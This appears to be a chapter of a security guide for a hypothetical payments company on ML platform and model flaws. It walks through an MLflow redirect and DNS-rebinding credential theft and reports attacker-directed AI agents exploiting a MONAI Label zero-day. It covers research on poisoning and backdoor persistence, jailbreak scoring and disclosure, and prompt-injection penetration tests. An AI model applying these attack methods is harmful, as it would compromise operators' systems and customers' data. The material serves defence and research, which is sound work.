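Cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets an attacker run JavaScript in someone else's browser, often has a modest severity score, which needs to be raised for machine-learning platforms. JupyterLab, a popular notebook program, shows the output of code on the same web page from which the user runs Python. JFrog found a flaw in MLflow that let a crafted settings file put JavaScript into that output. The script could then add Python code to the notebook and run it. JFrog recommends treating every cross-site scripting flaw in a machine-learning library as a way to run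 code.

### How attackers got cloud credentials through MLflow

MLflow has more than 60 million downloads a month. JFrog counted 38 MLflow CVEs of high or critical severity in two years, far more than for Jenkins, an older program that automates software builds. Anyone who runs MLflow should therefore expect frequent urgent updates, though such counts partly reflect how hard researchers look and don't prove that MLflow is worse written.

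The flaw that attackers exploited in August 2026, CVE-2026-64849, is in MLflow's webhooks, which are messages that it sends to other systems when something changes in the registry. A test endpoint lets a user try out a webhook and see the reply. MLflow was supposed to refuse addresses inside the company's own network, and had contained a protection against this since version 3.10.0. According to MITRE's *MLflow* (2026), the official record of the flaw, it checked only the original address. An attack could go as follows:

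1. The attacker creates a webhook that points to a website under the attacker's control, then calls the test endpoint. By default, neither step needs a login.
2. MLflow looks up the website's address, sees that it is on the public internet and approves it.
3. MLflow sends the test message. The website replies with a redirect to the cloud provider's metadata service, which issues temporary credentials.
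4. MLflow follows the redirect without checking the new address and shows the attacker the reply, which can contain the credentials.

The attack could also work without a redirect, because MLflow looked up the website's name once for the check and again when it sent the message. Someone who controls the name's record can answer with a public address the first time and an internal one the second, a trick known as DNS rebinding. One of the flaws in the diffusers library left a similar gap between check and use. To be safe, a program has to connect to the exact address it checked, and check every redirect the same way.

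SecurityWeek's *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* reports a warning from the security firm WatchTowr that attacks began within hours of CVE assignment. GitHub had reserved the CVE number on 20 July, so "assignment" presumably means the record's publication on 17 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after publication |
|---|---|---|
| 17 August | The record appears and names 3.15.0 as the fixed version | 0 |
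| 19 August | CISA adds the flaw to the KEV catalogue | 2 |
| 2 September | Deadline for federal agencies | 16 |
| 15 September | Next update at a company that patches on the 15th of each month | 29 |
| 29 September | Fix at an organisation that takes the median 43 days | 43 |

A company that patches on the first of each month would have updated on 1 September, one day before the federal deadline, but its server would still have been open to attack for two weeks. A monthly cycle is too slow for this kind of flaw, and so is the federal deadline for a server exposed to the internet. FedRAMP likewise calls monthly vulnerability scans insufficient, although most of its certified services relied on them.

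The 14-day deadline follows from CISA's judgement that the flaw gives only partial control. That is fair for MLflow itself, but the stolen credentials may give an attacker much more. If the payments company's MLflow server can write to the storage behind its registry, an attacker with the server's credentials could replace the fraud classifier. The company should raise a flaw's priority when the affected program runs under a powerful account, whatever the flaw's public rating. It should also give the MLflow server an account with very few permissions, and block the server's access to the metadata service if that access isn't needed.

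### When no patch exists

MONAI Label is an open-source tool that medical researchers use to label scans and train models. Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical Imaging Software* that it has no login by default. In September 2026, AI agents found a previously unreported flaw in MONAI Label, now numbered CVE-2026-133968, and used it to break into a university's server.

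The details come from a report Amazon published on 20 November, which *Amazon says Chinese hackers used Cairn AI tool to discover apparent zero-day* (Greig, 2026) quotes at length. On 10 September, Amazon's investigators found a server running Cairn, an open-source program that directs several AI agents in a penetration test. The attacker had left the server open to the internet, so the investigators could read the instructions and the agents' activity. The attacker had given the agents a list of addresses at East Asian universities and told them to "obtain shell access", the ability to run commands on a machine. The agents then chose each step themselves.

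Most of their attempts failed. They spent 16 hours and 148 steps on one target and tried more than 30,000 combinations of usernames and passwords on another, both without success. On the server with MONAI Label, they mapped the program's interface and found an upload feature that accepted a file name from the user. They could write files anywhere on the server by putting a path into that name.

According to Amazon, about 11 minutes passed between the mapping and the first such file. The agents gained full control of the server only in a later session, as Reed (2026) notes in *SecBlog Weekly 013*, although some headlines said that they took it over in those 11 minutes. The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (2026) explains how they gained control. The agents wrote a hostile script to a file that Python loads whenever it starts.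 They then asked MONAI Label to begin a training job, which started a new Python process and ran the script with administrator rights. The script opened a connection from the server back to the attacker.

Amazon found no earlier fix, advisory or mention of the flaw, so it has high confidence that the flaw was unknown. This is good evidence, but someone else could have known about the flaw and kept quiet. Amazon has only moderate confidence that the attacker is linked to China. Greig reports that the attacker used the same flaw against a second university, but Bureau of AI's *China-linked actor's AI agents on Cairn exploited a MONAI Label zero-day* (2026) describes this as Amazon's inference.

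Patching could not have protected the universities in September because there was no advisory or fix yet. *Cairn AI agents found a MONAI Label zero-day on their own* (Ferris, 2026) dates the fix to 18 November, ten weeks after the attack. Even then, users couldn't simply update, because no release contained the fix when the attack became public, according to *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (The Hacker News, 2026). *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 23 November and gave agencies until 26 November to deal with it.

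Isolation could have stopped this attack at several points. A login in front of the server would have kept the agents away from the upload feature. If MONAI Label had run without permission to change Python's own folders, the agents could not have planted the script where they did. Blocking outgoing connections would have cut the script off from the attacker. None of these measures requires knowing about the flaw in advance. A private network alone protects less, since the operator gave the agents a tunnel into the second university's network and told them to attack other machines there.

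Attackers also sometimes exploit flaws in well-known software before an advisory is published, and faster patching can't prevent those attacks. Moses, who heads information security at Amazon's integrated security group, reports that the company's decoy servers recorded an attempt to exploit flaws in the PHP programming language on 17 October 2026, four days before the public learned of them.

### Patching or isolating, then checking

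When an urgent flaw appears, the company should isolate the affected server before patching it, unless the patch takes only minutes. For an internal tracker, isolation may just mean closing its port to everything except the training cluster. The fraud classifier's model server is harder to isolate because live payments depend on it, but the company can allow connections only from the payment system and update one copy of the server at a time. FedRAMP accepts this kind of measure from cloud providers, which may not need to remove a flaw fully if they make it impossible to reach from the internet or to exploit automatically.

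The company should also separate its models from each other. JFrog found that KServe, a model-serving platform, isolated each model well, while Seldon Core loaded all of them into one container, where a hostile model could copy or alter the others. If the support assistant and the fraud classifier shared such a container, a hostile base model for the assistant could change which payments the company blocks. Even KServe's isolation depends on the host's operating system, so a flaw in the Linux kernel can let an intruder escape the container.

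After patching, the company should carry out these checks:

- Ask the running program for its version. The registry may hold a patched image while the server still runs the old one.
- Repeat the reachability test from outside, in case someone reopened the port during the update.
- Try a harmless version of the attack. For MLflow, an engineer can set up a test website that redirects to an internal page containing the word "test". The server should refuse to fetch it.
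- Look for signs that someone got in before the patch. For MLflow, this means searching the logs for webhook tests that nobody in the company made.
- Replace any credentials that the attacker could have read.

A reviewer should choose one recent KEV flaw that affected the platform and ask when the advisory appeared and when the company isolated the server, patched it and checked the result. The reviewer should also scan the company's public addresses independently and compare the findings with the inventory. A server missing from the inventory is a more serious finding than a late patch, because nobody would have patched that server at all.

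### Pinned versions and security updates

Patching conflicts with repeatable training. After a year, a container image pinned by digest will probably contain several known vulnerabilities, but updating its libraries may change the weights that the same data and seed produce.

Most of the platform isn't affected by this conflict. The version of the MLflow server or the model gateway doesn't affect the arithmetic of training, so the company can update them at any time. Only the software that takes part in the calculation needs special care, mainly the machine-learning framework, the mathematical libraries and the GPU driver. The PyTorch flaw that allowed code to run in weights-only mode needed this care because the fix was a new version of the framework.

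For the fraud classifier, the company can handle such an update in five steps:

1. Build a new image with the smallest change that removes the flaw, and give it its own digest. Other updates can wait for a regular monthly rebuild.
2. Train on the same saved dataset, with the same code and seed, once in the old image and once in the new one. The old image still has the flaw, so it should run on an isolated machine.
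3. Compare the hashes of the weights. If they match, the update didn't affect training. If they differ, compare the models' decisions and missed fraud with the tolerance set earlier from clean runs.
4. Repeat the run in the new image on a second machine. Two matching hashes give the company a new exact baseline.
5. Record both digests and the comparison in the registry. Keep the old image in an archive, and allow it to run only without credentials or network access.

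If a deterministic run takes six hours, running all three in sequence takes 18 hours, which fits within a three-day deadline. The company can also keep last week's classifier in production for a few extra days while it tests the new image, as long as the flaw doesn't affect the model server.

The fourth step also matters for security. An update provides an innocent explanation for changed weights, so an insider could use it to hide another change. Having a separate team repeat the run and get matching weights guards against this.

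GPU drivers are harder to manage because all containers on a machine share one driver. The company can update the driver on one machine, run the comparison there and then update the rest. It could keep one isolated machine on the old driver for a few months in case an investigator needs to repeat an older run exactly. After that, it can rely on the stored weights, hashes and records.

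## Handling flaws in the model itself

The payments company can patch its model server in an afternoon because the software's maker has already found the faulty code and released a fix. A flaw in a model's weights has no faulty line of code to fix, and it may appear only some of the time.

The severity of a flaw depends on the application. A support assistant that obeys an attacker is much more dangerous if it can issue refunds than if it can only write text. A flaw in an open-weight model can also pass to the models that other companies fine-tune from it, and a vulnerability scanner cannot link those models to the original.

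### Backdoors, leaked data and jailbreaks

The term "model vulnerability" covers several quite different problems. A model can contain a backdoor, or it can leak training data by repeating something it memorised, such as a customer's address from an old support conversation. It can also be vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.

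| | Backdoor | Leaked training data | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | An attacker altered the data or the weights | The model memorised individual records | Safety training doesn't cover every way of asking |
| Who can exploit it | Anyone who knows the trigger | Anyone who asks the right question | Anyone who finds or copies the prompt |
| How testers find it | Rarely, unless they know the trigger | By asking the model to complete known records | By trying many prompts |
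| What a lasting repair must do | Break the link between trigger and behaviour | Remove the record's influence on the weights | Make refusals hold up against new wording |

A backdoor usually means that someone attacked the company or its supplier, so the company has to investigate the attack as well as repair the model. A jailbreak is much weaker evidence that something went wrong in development. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) note in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers consistently find ways around the safeguards of even the most advanced models. If a model leaks data, repairing it does not protect records that outsiders have already extracted.

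### How few poisoned documents are enough

Earlier studies of poisoned training text assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of it. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to attack because they learn from more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

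With 250 poisoned documents in the training data, models of every size tested learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned existing models. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The payments company should therefore ask how many training examples an outsider could supply. A patient attacker could write several hundred support conversations, so the company might limit how many conversations from each customer enter the assistant's training data.

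The study is limited to backdoors that trigger simple behaviours, namely producing gibberish and, in smaller experiments, switching from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The team didn't test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more harmful behaviour would survive further training on clean data. They poisoned 0.1 percent of the text used to train models with up to four billion weights, then used clean data to train the models as agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in an innocent user's request. The largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts in 92.7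 percent of test cases, compared with 10.5 percent when the trigger was a rare string of symbols. After the first stage of training, the poisoned models averaged 58.5 percent on standard benchmarks and the clean one 58.3 percent, so these tests gave no warning of the poisoning.

Poisoning 0.1 percent of the training data takes about 100 million tokens, far more than the roughly 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The attack still worked some of the time at 0.0005 percent, or about 500,000 tokens.

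It is unclear whether larger models are more at risk. Hu and colleagues found that the attack worked better on larger models. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found the opposite for planted comments that made models favour one name over another. After instruction tuning, a model with 65 million weights kept about 40 percent of the effect, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15 percent. A general preference may be easier to train away than a response to a specific trigger.

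### What the CVE programme accepts

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) are the current rules for assigning CVE numbers and took effect on 25 August. They define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The organisations that assign numbers must not base their decision solely on whether a product uses AI. The table applies the rules to typical cases, though the outcomes for models depend partly on interpretation.

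| Case | What the rules say | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A hostile prompt makes an application reveal private data | An exploitable weakness in a product qualifies | CVE number |
| Someone plants a backdoor in a published model | Products modified to become malicious "may" qualify | Depends on the assigning organisation |
| A jailbreak gets past a model's safeguards | Bypassing "inherently imperfect" detection or mitigation normally doesn't qualify | Usually no number |
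| A published model repeats private training data | No specific rule, but it may harm confidentiality | Unclear |
| The payments company's own classifier has a backdoor | Products that were never public normally don't qualify | No number |

Under the rules, an organisation that can't reach a clear decision after a good-faith effort should lean towards assigning a number. It can also assign one when no fix exists, so the lack of a patch doesn't exclude model flaws.

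Many accepted AI flaws are in the software around the model. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists CVE-2024-3303, which let an attacker read a private issue in the development platform GitLab through prompt injection (text that a model mistakes for instructions). GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists CVE-2026-78379, in which a crafted prompt could make an Amazon agent tool run Python code without asking a human for consent. The makers fixed both flaws by changing software. According to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025), the programme's AI working group concluded that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves.

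The CVE rules require a single number for products that share vulnerable code. By analogy, one number could cover a base model and the models fine-tuned from it. But the rules refer to code, and fine-tuning changes the weights, so the company can't expect a public record to list its own fine-tuned versions.

### Whether model flaws need numbers and scores

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE number for a model is useful only if the model has failed at its intended function in a way that breaks security and the problem is specific enough for the number to help users fix it. In NVIDIA's view, jailbreaks and leaked data almost never meet these conditions, because every model is open to such attacks. The article compares a model to a database that answers an attacker's query. The database works as designed, and the fault lies with the application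 that let the query through. The article makes one exception, for deliberate backdoors in particular weight files, though NVIDIA would often prefer to handle even those through supply-chain checks.

This argument is convincing for jailbreaks that work on many models but weaker for leaked data. If only one model repeats a customer's card number, its users would want to know which version to replace.

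Zafran argues that model flaws take longer to fix after discovery because they lack identifiers, and Palo Alto Networks, in *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI*, wants new AI vulnerability standards built into the CVE programme. Both companies sell security products, but the practical case is sound for backdoors, because a company can search its records for a known bad model much more easily if everyone uses the same name for it. The identifier should come with the hashes of the affected files.

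Severity is harder to standardise because a model flaw's effects depend on how someone uses the model, while conventional scores are based largely on the software itself. Several newer schemes are meant to address this.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug-bounty programme for AI models, gives jailbreaks a score from 0 to 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV and BM are the shares of tested vendors and tested models that the jailbreak affects. The other two terms reflect how well the technique works across different subjects and how dangerous its outputs are. A jailbreak that gets full marks for both but affects only one vendor out of five and one model out of ten scores 6.65. A company that uses the affected model is as exposed as if the jailbreak scored 10.

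Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks in July 2026. It followed an episode in which, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, an alleged jailbreak led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic said the incident showed the industry had no consistent way to evaluate jailbreaks. The draft has levels from 0 to 4 and considers four things:

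- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into a working attack
- how easily an attacker can obtain it.

If an attacker gains nothing beyond existing tools, the level is 0 whatever the other answers. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw. This would have been serious in December 2021, when the draft assumes no other tool could find the flaw, but it would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it. A score can therefore go out of date even if the model doesn't change. The scale also wouldn't help the payments company much, because a customer who tricks the assistant into approving a refund gains no hacking ability, but the company still loses money.

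The AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP comes closest to what the company needs. Huang (2026) presented the latest version in March in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. According to *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)*, an unofficial summary, the system starts from the standard CVSS severity score and adds factors such as how independently an agent acts and which tools it can use. The company could do much the same on one page. For each service, it should write down who can send text to the model, what the model can do, and how often the attack works.

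### Choosing a repair

The speeds below are rough estimates for the payments company.

| Repair | Speed | Cost and side effects | Whether the flaw stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input or output filter | Hours | Cheap, but blocks some harmless requests | Only for attacks the filter recognises |
| Changed system prompt | Minutes | Almost free, but may change other answers | Unreliable, since the model may not follow it |
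| Fine-tuning | Days | Moderate computing cost, and may change other behaviour | Often weakens a backdoor without removing it |
| Unlearning | Days or weeks | Specialist work, and may damage related knowledge | The knowledge often returns |
| Full retraining | Hours for the classifier, impractical for the base model | A new model to evaluate, and different decisions for some customers | Yes, if the bad data is gone |
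| Rollback | Minutes | Loses later improvements | Yes, if the old version is clean |
| Withdrawal | Minutes | The service stops | Yes, for that service, but copies may remain elsewhere |

Filters are a good first response because they don't require a new model, but it is hard to decide how much to block. Anthropic says that its filters block a "safety margin" of requests, many of them harmless, and that it made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. A filter for a known trigger can be much narrower if the trigger is a strange string of symbols. If the trigger is an ordinary file path, as in the study by Hu and colleagues, blocking it may also block legitimate work.

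A system prompt contains the standing instructions that an application gives its model. The company could add "never reveal account numbers" within minutes, but the model receives this rule as more text, and many jailbreaks work by getting a model to disregard its instructions. A new system prompt is therefore a stopgap, and the company should rerun the attack many times before relying on it.

**Fine-tuning** seems a natural remedy for a backdoor, since the company fine-tunes its base model anyway. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this with coding agents in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. They used an ordinary backdoor and one they had strengthened to survive further training. A comment in a program's code triggered the backdoor, which made the agent send a file of credentials to an attacker. The team fine-tuned the models on clean examples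 and then used reinforcement learning to improve their coding. Before this training, the ordinary backdoor worked in all 100 tests. The table shows how many times out of 100 each backdoor worked afterwards.

| Model size | Ordinary backdoor, after fine-tuning | Ordinary backdoor, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened backdoor, after fine-tuning | Strengthened backdoor, after reinforcement learning |
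|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 8 | 7 | 21 | 22 |
| 7 billion weights | 20 | 20 | 74 | 76 |
| 30 billion weights | 7 | 8 | 37 | 36 |

Clean fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor's effect, but reinforcement learning did almost nothing to what remained. More fine-tuning on the same data reduced the effect further but did not eliminate it. In a separate test with the trigger placed as early as possible, the largest model's rate rose from 6 to 12 percent during reinforcement learning, though with only 100 tests that increase could be chance. The largest backdoored model solved 6.7 percent of benchmark tasks, while the clean original solved 33.7 percent, so a buyer who compared the two would have noticed a problem.

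Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, also found that ordinary backdoors lost 50 to 70 percent of their effectiveness after several rounds of fine-tuning, while ones designed to last kept over 99 percent. The company won't know in advance which kind it has. It could fine-tune the model specifically to ignore a known trigger, but would then have to check that close variations of the trigger don't still work.

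**Unlearning** tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model while leaving the rest intact. It would be useful for dealing with a leaked customer record, but the evidence that it lasts is poor. In one demanding test, a model unlearns a set of facts and is then retrained on some of them to see whether the others come back. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) cites a 2024 evaluation in which recovery rates exceeded 88 percent. The paper proposes a more resistant method but also warns that harmless fine-tuning on an unrelated task can accidentally undo unlearning.

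An attacker needs access to the weights to retrain a model, so the company can prevent that attack by keeping its weights private. But the company's own routine steps before deployment can also undo the unlearning. *KUDA* (2026) notes that supposedly removed information can return when someone fine-tunes the model on the data it was meant to keep, or quantises it (stores the weights less precisely to save memory). *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) adds that unlearned models have leaked information when users rephrased a question or translated it into another language.

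These failures suggest that unlearning mostly makes knowledge harder to reach. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes an experiment that changed a model's internal signals without altering its weights. The model's accuracy on a test of hazardous biology knowledge returned to 64.7 percent, compared with 64.4 percent before unlearning. The survey also reports the conclusion that existing unlearning methods are about as robust as safety fine-tuning. For a leaked record, the company should at least add an output filter and repeat the test after every fine-tuning or quantisation.

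Full retraining on corrected data is still the most dependable repair for the fraud classifier. Rollback is quicker, but last month's version of the assistant will have the same backdoor if it was built from the same base weights. Withdrawing a model makes sense when it can do serious harm and no other measure works quickly. The developer of an open-weight model can take down the download page but can't recall copies that other companies already have.

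### Where outsiders can report a flaw

Outsiders often find model flaws first, but they may have nowhere to report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. For jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, both companies ran bounty programmes that required researchers to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement could bar researchers from discussing a flaw even after the developer had fixed it, and it was unclear whether they could warn another developer whose model had the same flaw.

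Anthropic's newer channel for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without a confidentiality agreement, publish the finding at an agreed time, and tell other affected developers, but Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes. Google argued that such problems need long-term work and relied on feedback buttons in its products, which offer no way to describe a technique. SpaceXAI provided an email address for model problems, but when Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a jailbreak that produced chemical-weapon instructions, he received only an automated reply.

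Barton-Cooper and Gleave have a stake in this, since both have reported flaws themselves and Gleave leads an organisation that tests models for developers. Following established practice in software security, they propose that researchers keep a flaw secret for a limited time while the developer fixes it, and that an independent body receive reports and notify every affected developer. In July 2026, a group of university researchers released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI flaws to CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated disclosures of software flaws since 1988. The tool still depends on developers choosing to respond. CNAS (2026), a US think tank, wants the government to collect jailbreak reports centrally and assess their severity.

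The payments company needs its own channel for reporting flaws, because outsiders may find some that exist only in its fine-tuned assistant. It should publish an address, promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith within stated limits, and send reports to staff who can change the model. A useful report gives the exact prompt, the date, the service, and the number of attempts and successes. Without the number of attempts, engineers who try the prompt once and don't see the flaw may wrongly close the case.

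### A trigger in the base model

Suppose the company now runs nine services on four fine-tuned versions. A researcher announces that revision 3 of the open-weight base model has a backdoor, a certain phrase that makes the model follow whatever instruction comes next. The researcher reports that revision 2 doesn't have it. The company's registry contains these records.

| Version | Recorded parent | Services | What it does |
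|---|---|---|---|
| A | Base model, revision 3 | 2 | Answers customers in English |
| B | Base model, revision 2 | 4 | Summarises disputes for investigators |
| C | Version A | 2 | Answers customers in Spanish |
| D | Base model, revision 3 | 1 | Reads support tickets and runs commands for engineers |

A search for the hash of revision 3 finds A and D. It misses C, whose record lists A as its parent, so the company has to follow the parent links all the way back. Five services need repair, while B needs only a short test to confirm the researcher's finding. A scanner would find none of these versions even if revision 3 had a CVE number, because the company never published them.

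The company should deal with D first, although it serves only one group of engineers. Customers can put the trigger phrase into a support ticket, and D can run commands. Engineers remove that ability immediately and filter the phrase at all five services. They then test each version:

1. Try the trigger on revision 3, using the researcher's setup. If nothing happens, the test may be faulty. Some backdoors also become visible only after fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues saw little effect until their models had learned the chat format, so a quiet base model doesn't clear its descendants.
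2. Run the same prompts with and without the trigger, in the format each service uses. Turn the filter off so that the test measures the model itself.
3. Put the trigger in different places. After all its training, the smallest model tested by Zhan and colleagues responded in 7 of 100 tests with the trigger in random positions, but in none of 100 when it came as early as possible.
4. Make at least 300 attempts per version. If a version responds 1 percent of the time, 300 independent attempts have about a 5 percent chance of missing it.
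5. Turn the filter back on and repeat the test, adding misspelled and translated versions of the trigger.

Suppose A responds in 24 of 300 attempts, D in 60 and C in none. The company should still replace C too, after the more urgent repairs to D and A, because C descends from a model with a known backdoor. C could still respond slightly less than 1 percent of the time, and an attacker who knows the phrase can try it hundreds of times. Further fine-tuning might also change the rate.

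For a lasting repair, the company should fine-tune A and D again from revision 2 or another base model, then build C from the new A. It can reuse its saved datasets, but it should first remove any conversation containing the trigger, because training on the old model's answers could give the new model the same behaviour. It should also configure the release gate to reject revision 3 and every model derived from it, including quantised copies, whose hashes differ from the original's.

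A reviewer can check whether the company is ready for this by choosing a base-model revision and asking which live services depend on it. If staff need a week to find out, attackers would have that time to use the trigger in a real incident.

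## Penetration testing a deployed model

The payments company knows which phrase to try when a researcher announces a backdoor, but penetration testers start without that knowledge. They have a fixed time to find out what an attacker could do with the company's systems. They need to attack the models as well as the software around them.

### What each kind of test examines

A supplier who offers an "AI security test" may mean any of the activities in this table.

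| Activity | What people do | Typical result | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability scan | Run a program that compares versions and settings with lists of known flaws | A list of CVE numbers | Anything that isn't on the lists, including how the model behaves |
| Benchmark | Give a model a fixed set of inputs and count its failures | A score that allows comparison between models | Attacks outside the set, and the company's own tools and data |
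| Penetration test | Attack an agreed system within agreed rules | Working attacks and the access each one gave | Whatever the scope leaves out |
| AI red teaming | Play an attacker who tries to get harmful behaviour from a model | Examples of harmful behaviour, ideally with success rates | Weak servers and accounts, unless the team looks there too |

The support assistant can pass a conventional penetration test that never examines its model. Suppose the agreed scope is "the customer website and its interfaces". The testers look for open ports, send malformed requests and try to log in as someone else, but they send the assistant only a greeting. Their report may be accurate in finding no faults, yet a customer might still be able to talk the assistant into revealing another customer's dispute. That attack would use a valid account and a well-formed request, so a tester who checks only the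 web server would see nothing wrong. Srivastava's *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)* adds that a conventional web test may not reveal poisoned training data or an agent that someone can trick into unauthorised actions.

A red team that only chats with the assistant may spend two weeks on prompts and never notice that the experiment tracker's credentials would let an intruder replace the model.

### How many organisations test their models

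Databricks lists a lack of penetration testing as a separate risk, but it is hard to say how common this is. None of the surveys below measures how many deployed models have been penetration tested, and their questions all differ.

The highest figure comes from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), in which 64 percent of surveyed organisations had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deployment, up from 37 percent a year earlier. The 64 percent includes 40 percent that repeated the assessment periodically and 24 percent that did it once. However, an assessment could be little more than a questionnaire for the supplier.

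Surveys of AI-specific testing give lower figures. BetaNews' *77 percent of companies have seen breaches in their AI* (2024) reports that 14 percent of IT leaders said their companies were planning and testing for adversarial attacks on models. In BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025), 28 percent of organisations had carried out a full AI-specific security assessment. Datacentre Solutions' *Over 70% of global organisations are developing AI applications* reports that 33 percent of developers and quality-assurance staff used red teaming. According to THE Journal's *Education's AI Safety Blind Spot* (2026), only 6 percent of education organisations had red-teamed their AI. That survey had 225 respondents across ten industries, so the education figure may be based on about two dozen answers.

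The rise from 14 to 28 percent isn't evidence of progress, because the surveys used different questions and respondents. Several of the sponsors also sell AI security products. Still, most organisations probably don't attack their own models before release.

Unclear testing methods may be a bigger obstacle to securing AI than budget. Pentera (2026), which sells security testing, surveyed 300 US enterprises with at least 3,000 employees each. On average, they spent about $300,000 a year on penetration testing. Asked for their two biggest barriers to securing AI, 30 percent named unclear testing methods and 17 percent named budget.

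### Planning and running the test

OWASP's *AI security testing* outlines a general sequence that runs from setting objectives and scope to assessing the risk of what testers find. The payments company could follow these steps:

1. **Define the harmful results.** "The assistant behaves badly" is too vague to count. "The assistant issues a refund to a customer who isn't entitled to one" is something a program can check in the refund log. For the fraud classifier, a harmful result could be an approved payment that investigators consider fraudulent.

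2. **Map the access paths.** List everyone who can put text or data in front of each model. For the assistant, this includes customers, the staff who edit its reference documents, and anyone whose e-mail ends up in a support ticket.

3. **Agree rules and stopping conditions in writing.** The rules should name the permitted systems, accounts and hours, and say what happens to any data the testers obtain. Testers should stop if they see a real customer's data, reach a system outside the scope, or slow down live payments. Someone with the authority to halt the test must be reachable throughout.

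4. **Test the platform and the model together.** An attacker might place instructions in a support ticket, get the assistant to call an internal tool, and exploit a flaw in that tool. Separate teams for the model and the network could each miss the combination.

5. **Record exact versions and settings.** The record needs the hash of the weights, the system prompt, the temperature, the filters, the tools and the reference documents. It should also identify any AI model that carried out the attacks. Without these details, nobody can tell whether a later improvement comes from a fix or from a weaker test.

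6. **Retest after every fix and every retraining.** A repair can fail or create a new weakness. The release gate can run a saved set of attacks on each weekly classifier automatically, while a full test might take place twice a year and after any major change.

Testers don't need to aim for real damage. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, used harmless goals unrelated to the user's request, such as getting an assistant that was booking a tutoring session to log someone's blood pressure. Tests often mix up a model's ability to recognise danger with its ability to resist a stranger's instructions, and harmless goals separate the two. A model may refuse to delete files because it recognises the danger, yet still obey a stranger's instructions whenever they look innocent. The payments company could test whether text in a ticket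 makes the assistant change a dummy customer's preferred language. If it does, a harmful instruction might work by the same route.

The company should run the attacks with the filters on, to measure what customers are exposed to, and again with them off, to measure how much of the protection depends on the filters. A person should also check the scoring, because automatic graders are often models themselves and attackers can fool them too.

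### Choosing test cases

Two public guides help testers look beyond the attacks they already know. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, separates attacks on predictive AI, such as the fraud classifier, from attacks on generative AI, such as the assistant, and gives each class of attack an identifier. OWASP's AI Testing Guide, first released in full in November 2025, divides tests into four layers: application, model, infrastructure and data.

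The NIST taxonomy is better for deciding which attacks to try, and the OWASP layers are a quick way to see which parts of the system nobody has tested. The table combines them for the payments company. The layer assignments are approximate because some attacks cross several layers.

| Test case | NIST class | OWASP layer | Harmful result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tester varies a fraudulent payment's amount, time and merchant | Black-box evasion (NISTAML.025) | Model | The classifier approves it |
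| A tester adds mislabelled payments to a copy of the training data | Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) | Data | The data checks miss them, and a chosen purchase reference gets payments approved |
| A customer tries to override the assistant's instructions | Prompt injection (NISTAML.018) | Application | The assistant issues an undeserved refund |
| A support ticket contains instructions for the assistant | Indirect prompt injection (NISTAML.015) | Application | The assistant carries them out |
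| A customer asks the assistant to complete a known record | Data extraction (NISTAML.038) | Model | A real account number appears |
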